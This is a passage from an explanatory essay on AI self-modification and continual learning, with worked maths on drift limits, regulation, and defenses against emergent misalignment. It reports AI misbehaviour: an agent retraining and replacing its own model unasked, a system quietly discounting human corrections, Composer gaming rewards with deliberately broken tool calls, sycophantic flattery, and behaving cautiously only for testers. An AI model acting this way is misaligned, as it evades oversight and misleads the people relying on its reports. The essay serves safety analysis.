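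A parameter-only rule permits all of this because the edited model has the same layers, runs the same code and uses the same tools as before. But the model diagnosed its own weakness, designed the change and decided whether to keep it. Many people hope the rule will prevent this, but it doesn't restrict who makes the changes.

Models can also direct changes to their weights through ordinary training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025), a model wrote its own fine-tuning data and the instructions for using it. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (Irregular, September 2026), a coding agent on a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model that powered it, although nobody had told it to.

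### Reading a change

Changes to code are easier to inspect than weight updates. If the insurance company's assistant edits its code to give itself permission to issue refunds, a reviewer can find the line that does it. The reviewer has no such line to read when a weight update makes the assistant more generous with refunds.

Wang, Zhang and Shao's test with planted edits shows how useful it is to be able to read code changes. Claude Opus 5 correctly judged whether an edit was tampering 90.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When models had to find the tampering within a full rewrite, GPT-5.6 Sol located 86.7% of the planted cases and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored only 56.2%, so an auditor has to understand what the code does. Two weight files offer nothing comparable to read, and Rao and colleagues found no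 reliable warning of misalignment in the weights of a small adapter.

The contrast is weaker when people or models edit weights by hand. "Add 0.5 to this parameter in every linear-attention layer" is easier to read than most software changes. Fan and colleagues argue that people can review and undo such edits as they would a change to a program. In another experiment, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, and the model found the damage because one weight was 1,397 times the typical size for its matrix. But ordinary training spreads small changes over millions or billions of weights, so none of them stands out like this.

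Even when people can read a change, they may not know its effect. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that people can inspect an agent's code before testing it, but that inspection doesn't establish what the agent can do. The three-attempt workflow illustrates this. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that self-modifying agents could change far faster than people can audit them. A company benefits from readable code only if someone competent reads it before it runs.

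### Undoing a change

Restoring a saved version undoes either kind of change, but it is harder to remove one bad change and keep the later good ones.

Suppose the company makes two weight updates, u₁ and u₂, and later discovers that u₁ was harmful. If it has stored both, it can subtract u₁ and get θ + u₂. But training computed u₂ for a model that already contained u₁, so nobody has trained or tested the resulting model, and only testing will show whether it works well.

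Removing an old code change can cause similar trouble, because later code may depend on it. The failure is often easier to notice, since a program that calls a missing function usually stops with an error message, while a model with mismatched weights still produces fluent answers.

Some hand-made edits to weights can be reversed from their description alone. The company could subtract the added 0.5 and recover the old values, apart from rounding. Fan and colleagues' model repaired its damaged copy by capping extreme weights, which can't be reversed this way because the cap discards the values above it.

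In practice, the main obstacle to reversal is that nobody notices the problem in time. By the end of their runs, the best hyperagents contained an average of 5.2 flagged edits, and the best Darwin Gödel Machine agents contained 3.5. Reverting to a version before the first flagged edit would have meant losing most of the improvements. The archive made rollback possible at every round, but selection was based on scores, which gave no reason to roll back.

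### What each kind of change can reach

The strongest argument for the parameter-only rule is that changes to code can do things that changes to weights can't. New code can connect the assistant to a payment system, give it access to more files, or create a memory that lasts between conversations. It can loosen the limits of a fixed network by replacing the model with a larger one or removing the cap on how much the model may write. It can also switch off a check that used to stop a payment.

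Changes to code can also alter how the system learns. Wang, Dorchen and Jin describe a system that gradually reduces the weight it gives to human corrections while its performance on its main task keeps improving. Its developers could keep supplying corrections without realizing that they now had almost no effect.

Freezing the model isn't enough to keep an agent within known limits. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Suh (2026) argue that repeated self-revision brings shrinking gains as long as the set of possible changes stays fixed, and that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge this set. They conclude that auditors should track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model. They propose an experiment to test the argument but haven't run it.

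These dangers depend on permissions, however, which can be limited separately, so a program can be allowed to rewrite itself completely but not to send an email. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also kept the final test problems and the process for selecting agents out of the agents' reach.

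Conversely, an assistant that can only update its weights can write and run any of this code if it already has a command line, a password for the customer database and permission to edit files. With that access, it is more dangerous than the self-rewriting program, which runs in an isolated environment.

Changes stored as text have a further disadvantage. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* generally favors text, but acknowledges that an agent could copy itself more easily if everything it had learned were in ordinary files. An agent whose changes were in its weights would have to copy the model too, which is much larger and usually better guarded.

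If nothing else limits an agent, letting it rewrite its code is riskier than letting it update its weights, because it can then give itself more access. If a separate system controls access and protects the checks, it is much less clear which is riskier. The company then has to consider that it can read code changes but mostly can't read weight changes.

### Testing the old and new versions together

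Engineers can test some code changes exactly. If a payment function must reject every amount above $500, they can check the condition directly, and sometimes prove that it always holds. They can't do this for a rule that exists only in the model's weights. But most of an agent's behavior comes from the model and the scaffold together, so engineers need to test even ordinary code changes on realistic tasks.

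Scoring each new version by itself can miss a decline in safety. *DoppelVet* (2026) found that agents can keep updates that their own checker can't distinguish but that lead to different safety outcomes. Its method compares candidate versions before the agent commits to one. Over ten generations of self-updates, safety declined in 0.43% of runs with this method, compared with 30.39% without it.

Comparing versions on the same questions also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose an old version answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and a new one answers 54. If the two versions answered different questions, the 4-point difference would have a standard error (its typical random error) of about 7 points and would mean very little. If they answered the same questions, and the new version gained six correct answers and lost two, the standard error would be only about 2.8 points. Fan and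 colleagues' model tested its own edits this way, with the same random seeds for both versions. The method works equally well for a new prompt, tool or set of weights, and for measuring refusals instead of accuracy.

When the insurance company changes the weights and the scaffold in the same week, it should test all four combinations of old and new. Suppose the old system mishandles 1% of claims, either change alone raises this to 2%, and both together raise it to 10%. Reviewers who assess each change separately might accept both and miss the problem, which appears only when the changes are tested together.

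## Judging a system that keeps updating after release

So far, the insurance company has handled each weekly update separately, by training a copy of the assistant, testing it and releasing it. But each version becomes the starting point for the next, so over a year the assistant that customers use can become very different from the one that passed the original tests.

Continual learning is the persistent updating of a system while it is in use. An agent can keep what it learns in its weights, context, memory, scaffold or tools, and writers disagree about which of these count. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* includes lasting changes to text, such as a shared memory file. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes to the weights. A parameter-only rule permits only this narrower kind.

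### How small permitted changes add up

The company might limit each update by comparing the new version's answers with the previous version's. One way to do this is with total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. If P and Q are the two versions' probabilities for each possible answer y to a prompt, then

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where the maximum is over every set of answers A, such as all the answers that approve a claim. The distance is 0 if the versions have the same probabilities and 1 if they have no possible answers in common.

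Suppose last week's assistant approved a particular claim 60% of the time, passed it to a colleague 30% of the time and rejected it 10% of the time. This week's figures are 53%, 34% and 13%. The changes are 7, 4 and 3 percentage points, and half their sum is 7, so the distance is 0.07.

If the company lets each update move the assistant by up to 0.07 from the previous version, then N updates can move it by up to 0.07 × N from the original. This limit is 0.98 after 14 updates and 1.05 after 15. Since the distance can never exceed 1, the rule excludes no behavior from the fifteenth update onward. If an assistant starts by refusing 98% of improper refund requests, its refusal rate could drop by 7 percentage points with each weekly update and reach zero after 14 weeks, with every update inside the limit.

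Real updates may partly cancel out. If each of 52 updates raises or lowers the refusal rate by half a point at random, the typical change over the year is about 0.5 × √52, or 3.6 points. If they all lower it, the change is 26 points. Customers who want refunds will reward generous answers every week, so training on their ratings is likely to lower the refusal rate each time.

A limit measured from the original version doesn't weaken in this way. If every later version must stay within 0.07 of the original, the limit is as strict after 1,500 updates as after one. It also keeps the original tests useful. If the original gave a harmful answer to some prompt 0.1% of the time, a later version within the limit can do so at most 7.1% of the time. But that is 71 times the original rate, so rare and serious harms need a much tighter limit of their own.

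A fixed reference point also blocks some useful learning. If the company changes its rules so that the right answer to a question goes from yes to no, the assistant has to move by nearly 1 on that question. The company can test the current version thoroughly and make it the new reference, but the assistant can then move by another 0.07. With a new reference every quarter, it could move by 8 × 0.07 = 0.56 in two years. A change of reference should therefore require as much testing as the original release did. Proving that such a limit holds for all prompts, not only the tested ones, is a separate problem.

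### Three systems that learned from their users

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known early case. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Microsoft launched Tay on Wednesday, March 23, 2016, and apologized that Friday for its offensive tweets. Tay's website had promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, blamed a coordinated attack within the first 24 hours.

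Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reports that many people believe users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that Tay learned the phrases as well as repeating them. If most of the tweets were simple repetition, Tay didn't have to learn anything to produce them. The case shows how quickly the public can find a weakness, but it is poor evidence about weight updates.

The evidence is much better for OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took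 about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

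OpenAI's user trials measure thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had trained the update on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to flatter people to get good ratings will do well in a trial that counts them. The insurance company should judge each update by at least one measure that was not used in its training.

GPT-4o's weights did not change while people used it, since OpenAI trained and tested a new version before releasing it. A 2026 product comes closer to continual learning. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its programming model Composer on live use, a practice that Daily Dose of Data Science says it described in March 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain the cycle:

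- Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards.
- It adjusts all the weights using those rewards.
- It runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. If each version could differ from the last by 0.07, the accumulated limit would become meaningless after 75 hours.

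In a comparison on live users, the method made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in a user's code and made users 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one that reads files, so the method also taught Composer to cheat by making broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0. With a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt scores −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a broken call.

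Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because Cursor didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. It made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Neither habit required new code or a new architecture.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of such cheating but also makes it harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't done. That is plausible for programming, where a user can see that an edit is missing, but less convincing for conversation, where people may like being flattered, as they did with GPT-4o. The claims assistant falls in between, because a customer will notice an unanswered question but has no reason to complain about an undeserved payment.

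### What the leading labs do

Composer's weights stay fixed between releases, so even Cursor can test each version before releasing it. The leading labs release updates less often. In January 2026, the Oxford initiative wrote that models such as Claude don't learn from their conversations with users, and that their developers train, test and release new versions in separate steps. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a model in a chat doesn't change its weights. As of early December 2026, no leading lab appears to have announced a different practice for its main models.

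Even when updates are released separately, a customer can miss one. OpenAI's release notes list a May 28, 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in ChatGPT and in the service that other companies build on, and the model kept its name. A company that tested GPT-5.5 Instant in early May could have been relying on out-of-date results in June. The insurance company should ask its supplier whether a model's name refers to one fixed version.

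### Why test results expire

The Oxford initiative describes how a government safety institute receives a model M, tests it and reports on it before the public uses it. If the model learns while in use, people soon use updated versions, M′ and then M″, that nobody has tested. The initiative illustrates this with an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot.

CodeBot might learn about software vulnerabilities from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons, and an early finding that its ability was limited would then no longer hold. Such learning would also weaken the protection that comes from filtering dangerous material out of pre-training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, which is about 300,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. A popular product could collect that much text in days, though a single user would struggle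 to supply it.

CodeBot might also become easier to persuade. Most people who object to a refusal have an honest purpose, and they are happier if the model then gives in. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who object are honest. The other five are just as pleased to get what they asked for, so all 100 ratings train CodeBot to give in, and its refusals can weaken even if nobody attacks it.

In a third scenario, CodeBot learns to recognize the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and responds to them more cautiously than to questions from ordinary users. Its test results would then stay good while its everyday behavior got worse.

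How long a test result stays reliable depends on how much the system changes. After one small update, an old result is usually still a good guide, although Bakman and colleagues' fragile models show that this isn't always true. Tests can also miss behavior in a model that never changes. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its existing tests had not captured unwanted behavior in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Testing more often replaces outdated results, but it won't reveal a behavior that no test covers.

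Testing every version thoroughly is expensive. Catching a one-in-a-thousand problem takes about 3,000 test answers per version. A product that updates every five hours has about 1,750 versions a year, so it would need more than 5 million test answers a year for each such behavior. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan considers current evaluation methods too expensive to run continually.

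Repeated testing can also make the test less reliable. A system that learns from all its conversations also learns from its testers', and both Chan and the Oxford initiative warn that it may learn to pass the test. The insurance company can avoid much of this by testing a copy that has stopped learning and keeping the questions and scores out of all later training data. Its staff could still overfit to the test if they keep adjusting the training until the system answers the same questions correctly, so some questions should be new each time.

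Chan suggests some checks that take fewer resources. Classifiers can screen answers while people use the system, and those that read the model's activations need a fraction of the compute that a separate language model does. Metamorphic testing checks relationships that should hold even when the right answers change. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally well by day and by night, even if the laws change. Similarly, the claims assistant should reach the same decision if the customer's name changes, even after the company revises its payout rules. The company can check this without writing a new answer key. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they probably won't be enough.

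The Oxford initiative hopes that engineers will eventually check a model's internal mechanisms instead of its answers. If they knew, say, the 50 features that produce refusals, they could check those features after every batch of training and might see damage before it affected behavior. No mature method does this for a model that keeps learning. Such a method would also have to account for misalignment from different training sets, which Li and colleagues found can follow almost unrelated directions inside the same model.

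Until then, the initiative proposes keeping detailed logs of what a system has learned, using separate components for stable safety behavior and new learning, and re-evaluating the system when its drift exceeds a set limit. It acknowledges that none of these methods is fully developed.

### Whether goals drift too

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests three ways a system's goals and values could change after release. Such a change would be harder to describe than a change in refusal rate.

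Developers lose control over what the training rewards once a system is released. A lab can remove training tasks that encourage bad behavior before release, but afterward the system learns from whatever job it has. The essay compares this with how work changes people. Staff who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often become better at manipulation. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

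A second route is value systematization, the researcher Richard Ngo's term for coming to treat existing values as examples of a simpler, broader value. Suppose the claims assistant has learned to be polite, to settle valid claims quickly and to avoid complaints. It might come to treat all three as ways of keeping customers happy, and then start paying invalid claims. According to the essay, agents are likely to reflect on their goals when those goals conflict, when the agents face situations their developers never considered, or when developers ask them to. A continual learner could also keep the conclusions it reaches.

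The essay acknowledges that several researchers disagree about how much agents will reflect on their goals. An agent can think hard about how to settle a claim without asking whether claims are worth settling. The essay replies that planning often involves questioning smaller goals, and that this habit could spread to larger ones. It also points out that some changes of this kind would be good, such as extending moral concern to animals.

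Finally, values could spread between copies of a model that share a memory or weight updates. The essay draws on Alex Mallen's argument that this process favors some values over others. A copy that wants influence over later copies has a reason to pass that desire on, while a copy that only wants to write tidy code has no such reason. There is some evidence that values can spread indirectly. Adele Lopez documented cases in which chatbot personas persuaded users to post prompts online that would help other people bring out the same persona.

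The evidence for these routes is uneven. Narrow training can certainly have broad effects, and both GPT-4o and Composer learned bad habits from user feedback. Value systematization and direct spread between copies are predictions about agents that learn far better than today's. The essay expresses cautious optimism that better character training (training that instills stable values) could make a model's character hard to override, and suggests repeating some of it throughout a system's use. It also describes possible benefits of continual learning, such as quicker correction of problems and written memories that people can monitor.

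### What forgetting limits and what it erases

Neural networks tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model with two weights, which predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows why. Earlier training set both weights to 1, so the inputs (1, 1) correctly give 2. The model then trains on a single new example, where the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. Because x₂ is 0, the gradient for w₂ is zero, so training changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The model now gets the new example right, but it gives 4 for the old inputs instead of 2.

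The model could have fit both examples, since weights of 3 and −1 get both right. Training didn't reach those weights because nothing in the new data penalized errors on the old example. If the developer mixes the old example into the new training data, a method called replay, training reaches them.

Forgetting is a practical problem in manufacturing. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines models that help Bosch decide when machines need maintenance, using five years of data on 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse on older ones still in production, and the factories generated too much data to keep it all. Methods designed for continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning.

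Chan thinks forgetting is a smaller problem than it used to be, because large models have more capacity and less interference between tasks. Developers can also use replay or put new learning into a LoRA adapter. But Chan points out that adapters typically handle a single step of learning instead of building on one another, so they are an incomplete solution for a system that has to learn for years.

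Forgetting can make a system safer by stopping changes from piling up, but only if later data don't reinforce those changes. Suppose a bad batch of data raises the assistant's rate of wrongful payments by 10 points, and each weekly update after that erases a tenth of the remaining effect. After 22 weeks, only about 1 point is left. But if customers reward generosity every week, each update renews the effect.

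The same process can erase safety training. The assistant had already learned to refuse dangerous requests, but insurance customers rarely make them, so the weekly data contain almost no examples of refusing. The loss can be large. Chan mentions that the researcher Jack Morris turned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b into something like a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, just by training it on a small collection of web text. Every week, the company should therefore include refusals in the training data and test for them, even though they are unrelated to claims.

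Methods that prevent forgetting preserve bad lessons as well as good ones. Chan asks whether existing techniques could protect only a model's core values. One candidate, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. It is hard to find the weights that matter for, say, honesty, and to be sure that the values they support are the right ones before protecting them.

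Loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn, also limits drift. One cause involves units that output a weighted sum or zero, whichever is larger. If training makes the sum negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. A small change to its weights then doesn't affect the loss, so their gradient is zero and training stops changing them. A network with many such units changes less, but it also responds less to correction. Nobody chooses when this happens, so a system could stop learning just after it has learned a harmful behavior.

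### How regulators treat updates

A regulator can approve every new version of a system or approve a process for making them. The US Food and Drug Administration does the second with its predetermined change control plans. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended changes to a device, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

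The guidance covers both models that update automatically and those that people retrain, according to a summary by StarFish Medical, a consultancy. Healthcare Dive, reporting on the December 2024 version, explains that planned changes must be specific, makers must be able to verify them, and the device must keep its intended use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new submission. A maker would be unlikely to get approval for a plan to let a device learn whatever users teach it, because the maker couldn't say in advance what would change.

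The details of a plan determine whether small losses can add up. Suppose software catches 95% of the fractures on X-rays. If the plan lets each version score up to 1 percentage point below the previous one, the software could fall to 85% after ten updates. Statisticians know this problem from drug trials, where they call it biocreep. A plan that requires every version to catch at least 94% avoids it.

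Generative AI fits this approach less well. On August 18, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it asks for comments on 26 questions (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). One difficulty is that a device may change because another company updates the general-purpose model inside it (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The device maker can't plan a change that it doesn't control. Other countries may adopt change control plans too, since an international forum of device regulators has finalized principles for them (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

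The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea for high-risk systems. Once those rules apply, changes that a provider specified at the system's first assessment won't count as a substantial modification, even if the system makes them by learning in use.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is in the AI Act's "systemic risk" category. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. If the original developer keeps training its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model at a later stage.

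The insurance company is very unlikely to reach this threshold. For a given model, training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so if the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the company would have to train it on about 5 trillion more. With 2,000 conversations a week at 1,000 tokens each, it trains on 104 million tokens a year. Even if regulators added all the updates together, reaching the threshold would take about 48,000 years. By contrast, a limit of 0.07 on each weekly update stops limiting the total change after 15 weeks.

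## Setting a limit that holds

A useful limit on updates must rule out the behavior the insurance company fears, and the company must be able to enforce it. Developers can restrict which weights training may change, how much the model's answers may change, or which values the weights may take. They can also restrict what the assistant can do, whatever its weights are.

### Freezing layers and limiting rank

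A developer freezes a layer by keeping its weights fixed during training. Suppose the company freezes every layer except the last, which uses features that the earlier layers compute. One feature, h, is 1 for a valid claim and −1 for an invalid one, and the assistant approves a claim if w·h is above zero, where w is a weight in the last layer. If training changes w from 1 to −1, the assistant switches from approving only valid claims to approving only invalid ones, although every other layer stays the same.

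Freezing layers guarantees that if they compute exactly the same features for two inputs, the assistant will treat those inputs alike after any update. But a capable language model already makes most of the distinctions that a harmful rule would need.

Low-rank updates have the same weakness, since a rank-1 adapter was enough to cause broad misalignment. A rank-8 update leaves a layer's output unchanged for any input perpendicular to eight directions, but training fits those directions to the data, and real inputs are rarely perpendicular to all eight.

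An adapter does keep the change in a small file that the company can remove. Both restrictions also leave fewer weights to analyze, which makes some stronger limits easier to prove.

### What a KL limit allows

A KL penalty discourages changes in the model's answers rather than its weights. The developer adds λ·KL(new ‖ old) to the loss, as in Soligo and colleagues' experiment, but this doesn't cap the change. With λ = 0.1, a divergence of 5 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) adds 0.5 to the loss. Training will still make that change if it lowers the rest of the loss by more than 0.5. To enforce a limit, the developer has to measure the divergence afterward and reject the update if it is too high.

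Suppose the company rejects any update that moves the assistant by more than 0.01 nats per response. Pinsker's inequality converts this figure into total variation distance:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

The result is √0.005, or about 0.07, so for any given prompt, the probability of any behavior can change by at most about 7 percentage points.

That is a meaningful limit for common behaviors, but it says little about rare ones. If the old model does something harmful with probability p and the new one does it with probability q, the divergence is at least

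q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

When p is one in a million, q can reach about 0.00157, or about one in 640, before this expression exceeds 0.01. At 2,000 conversations a week, the harmful behavior could therefore rise from about one case a decade to about 160 a year without breaking the limit. Holding q to one in 100,000 would take a limit of about 0.000014 nats, roughly 700 times as strict. Under that limit, no answer's probability could move by more than about 0.3 percentage points, so the assistant could hardly learn anything.

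The way the company measures the divergence matters as well:

- If it puts the old model first and measures KL(old ‖ new), a limit of 0.01 lets the same behavior rise to about one in 100. This version averages over what the old model writes, which almost never includes the behavior.
- If the limit is 0.01 nats per token, a response of 500 tokens can use up 5 nats. The behavior could then rise from one in a million to 41%.
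- The company can only estimate the divergence, by sampling the new model's answers and comparing the probabilities that the two versions give them. If the behavior occurs once in 640 answers, a sample of 1,000 has a 21% chance of containing no example of it.
- An average over many prompts doesn't limit any single prompt. An average of 0.01 nats over 1,000 prompts could be 10 nats on one of them and zero on the rest.

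A limit on divergence from the old model has a further gap if that model only imitates people the company trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that two models can both be close to a third in KL divergence without being close to each other. Suppose the company's staff never reveal a customer's medical records, but a model trained to imitate them does so once in 1,000 answers. The staff's divergence from the imitation is only about 0.001 nats. A new version that behaves exactly like the imitation has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the staff, because it sometimes reveals records and they never do.

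Cohen and colleagues also prove that a KL limit does little to restrain a capable agent in unfamiliar situations if the old model is an ideal Bayesian predictor. Such a predictor can't rule out simple behaviors in circumstances it has never seen. Suppose it gives a probability of one in 1,000 that, after some unprecedented event, the people it imitates would pursue a reward by any means. An agent could then adopt that policy permanently while diverging from the old model by a total of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The theorem is about idealized systems, and today's models are too weak to show the full effect. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mixtral language model with reinforcement learning, they found the result bad but not catastrophic.

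Limiting only total variation would be worse. A limit of 0.07 lets the new model do something in 7% of its answers that the old model would never do. Any finite limit on KL(new ‖ old) rules this out, because KL(new ‖ old) would be infinite in that case.

### Testing defenses during training

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tests whether a KL penalty and several alternatives prevent narrow training from causing broad misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. They also checked whether each defense interfered with harmless learning.

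Some of the defenses need explaining. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, in this case "evil". The researchers added it to the activations during training, so that the weights had less to gain from moving that way themselves, and left it out afterward. For inoculation prompting, they used a system prompt telling the model that it was an evil assistant. They also tried mixing in 5% of ordinary, safe examples, chosen either at random or by a score:

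(loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / loss of aligned model

An example with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5, while one with losses of 1.05 and 1.0 scores 0.05. A misaligned model would predict high-scoring examples badly, so training on them works against misalignment.

The table gives the average rate of misaligned answers across the four fields, followed by two measures of harmless learning. In the algebra task, symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings. The math column shows a smaller model's accuracy after reinforcement learning; its accuracy beforehand was 66.3%.

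| Defense | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Swapped-symbol algebra | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 37.7% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0% | 87.7% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 39.2% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 38.4% | 91.0% |
| Random safe examples | 2.2% | 38.2% | 91.3% |
| Selected safe examples | 1.0% | 38.5% | Not tested |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the misalignment, but it stopped the model from learning the new algebra at all. That task requires answers the original model would almost never give, and the penalty discourages such answers whether they are correct or harmful. The penalty did not hurt performance on reading questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without it. The persona vector worked well in supervised fine-tuning but ruined the reinforcement learning.

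Kaczér and colleagues consider the selected examples the best choice overall, but 13.4% of answers were still incoherent with them, compared with 18.1% without any defense and 1.3% with the KL penalty. Most of the scores come from single training runs.

A low rate of misaligned answers on standard questions can mean that the misalignment now depends on a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When they asked the model its name in the format of those 90 questions, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Most models trained with an inoculation prompt almost never gave that answer until the researchers put the prompt back, which raised the rate to nearly 100%.

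### Learning from the model's own answers

The training method also affects how far a model moves. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just written, while supervised fine-tuning usually uses answers from another source.

Suppose the assistant gives a wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, correct answer A 30% of the time and correct answer B 10% of the time. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio of A to B, the new probabilities are 75% for A and 25% for B. The divergence from the old model is ln 2.5, or about 0.92 nats. If training instead makes the model always give answer B, accuracy is still 100%, but the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

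In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that the first solution is the closest one that is always correct, and that, in a simplified setting, on-policy reinforcement learning converges to the closest successful model in its family of models. In their experiments with language models and a simulated robot, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning that reached the same accuracy on the new task.

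They then looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model forgets. In a small image-recognition network, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Total variation distance explained 80%, and three measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. KL divergence remained a good predictor in language models, where it explained 71%.

Other experiments found a looser connection. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and lost performance, and some models that moved further forgot less. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that both safety and helpfulness declined as models moved away from their starting point during training on math problems, though larger models declined less.

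On-policy training is therefore a good default, but it doesn't set a limit. If the old model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the closest model that always succeeds is 6.9 nats away. On-policy training also moves the model toward whatever earns a reward, including cheating. It helps only partly with conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, then repeated the inoculation prompt after training. The model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Training on its own answers made little difference for Qwen3-32B.

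### Capping how much likelier an answer can become

A stricter limit applies to every answer separately. The company could require that

P_new(y | x) ≤ β·P_old(y | x)

for every prompt x and answer y. If β is 2, a behavior with a probability of one in a million can rise to at most two in a million. This cap also keeps the KL divergence below ln β, while a cap on KL divergence doesn't limit the ratio.

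*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses rejection sampling to enforce such a cap while people use the model. In the method's simplest form, the new model drafts an answer, and a program divides the new model's probability of writing it by the old model's. If this ratio is at most β, the program keeps the draft. Otherwise, it keeps the draft with probability β divided by the ratio. If it discards the draft, it asks for another. If β = 2 and the new model is 1,000 times as likely as the old one to write a draft, the program keeps that draft only 0.2% of the time. Discarding drafts makes the remaining answers more common, so if the program discards half the drafts, the effective cap is 2β.

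To choose β, the company sets the highest rate of violations it can accept and collects answers from the old model, which it already considers safe. Suppose 5 of 1,000 old answers break a rule, and the new model is twice as likely to give those answers. The estimated rate for the new model is then 1%. Prinster and colleagues repeat this calculation for a range of caps, starting from the safest, and stop before the estimate, with an allowance for error, exceeds the acceptable rate. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the expected rate of violations then stays at or below the acceptable rate.

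The guarantee assumes that future prompts resemble the ones in the sample, and it covers only the rule the company measured. A thousand old answers are too few to support a tolerance of one in a million. The company has to run both versions and sometimes generate several drafts, which takes computing time. If a policy change makes a formerly rare answer correct, the cap will suppress that answer too. But in a task of designing biological sequences, moderate limits improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts on unusable designs.

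### Proving a region of weights safe

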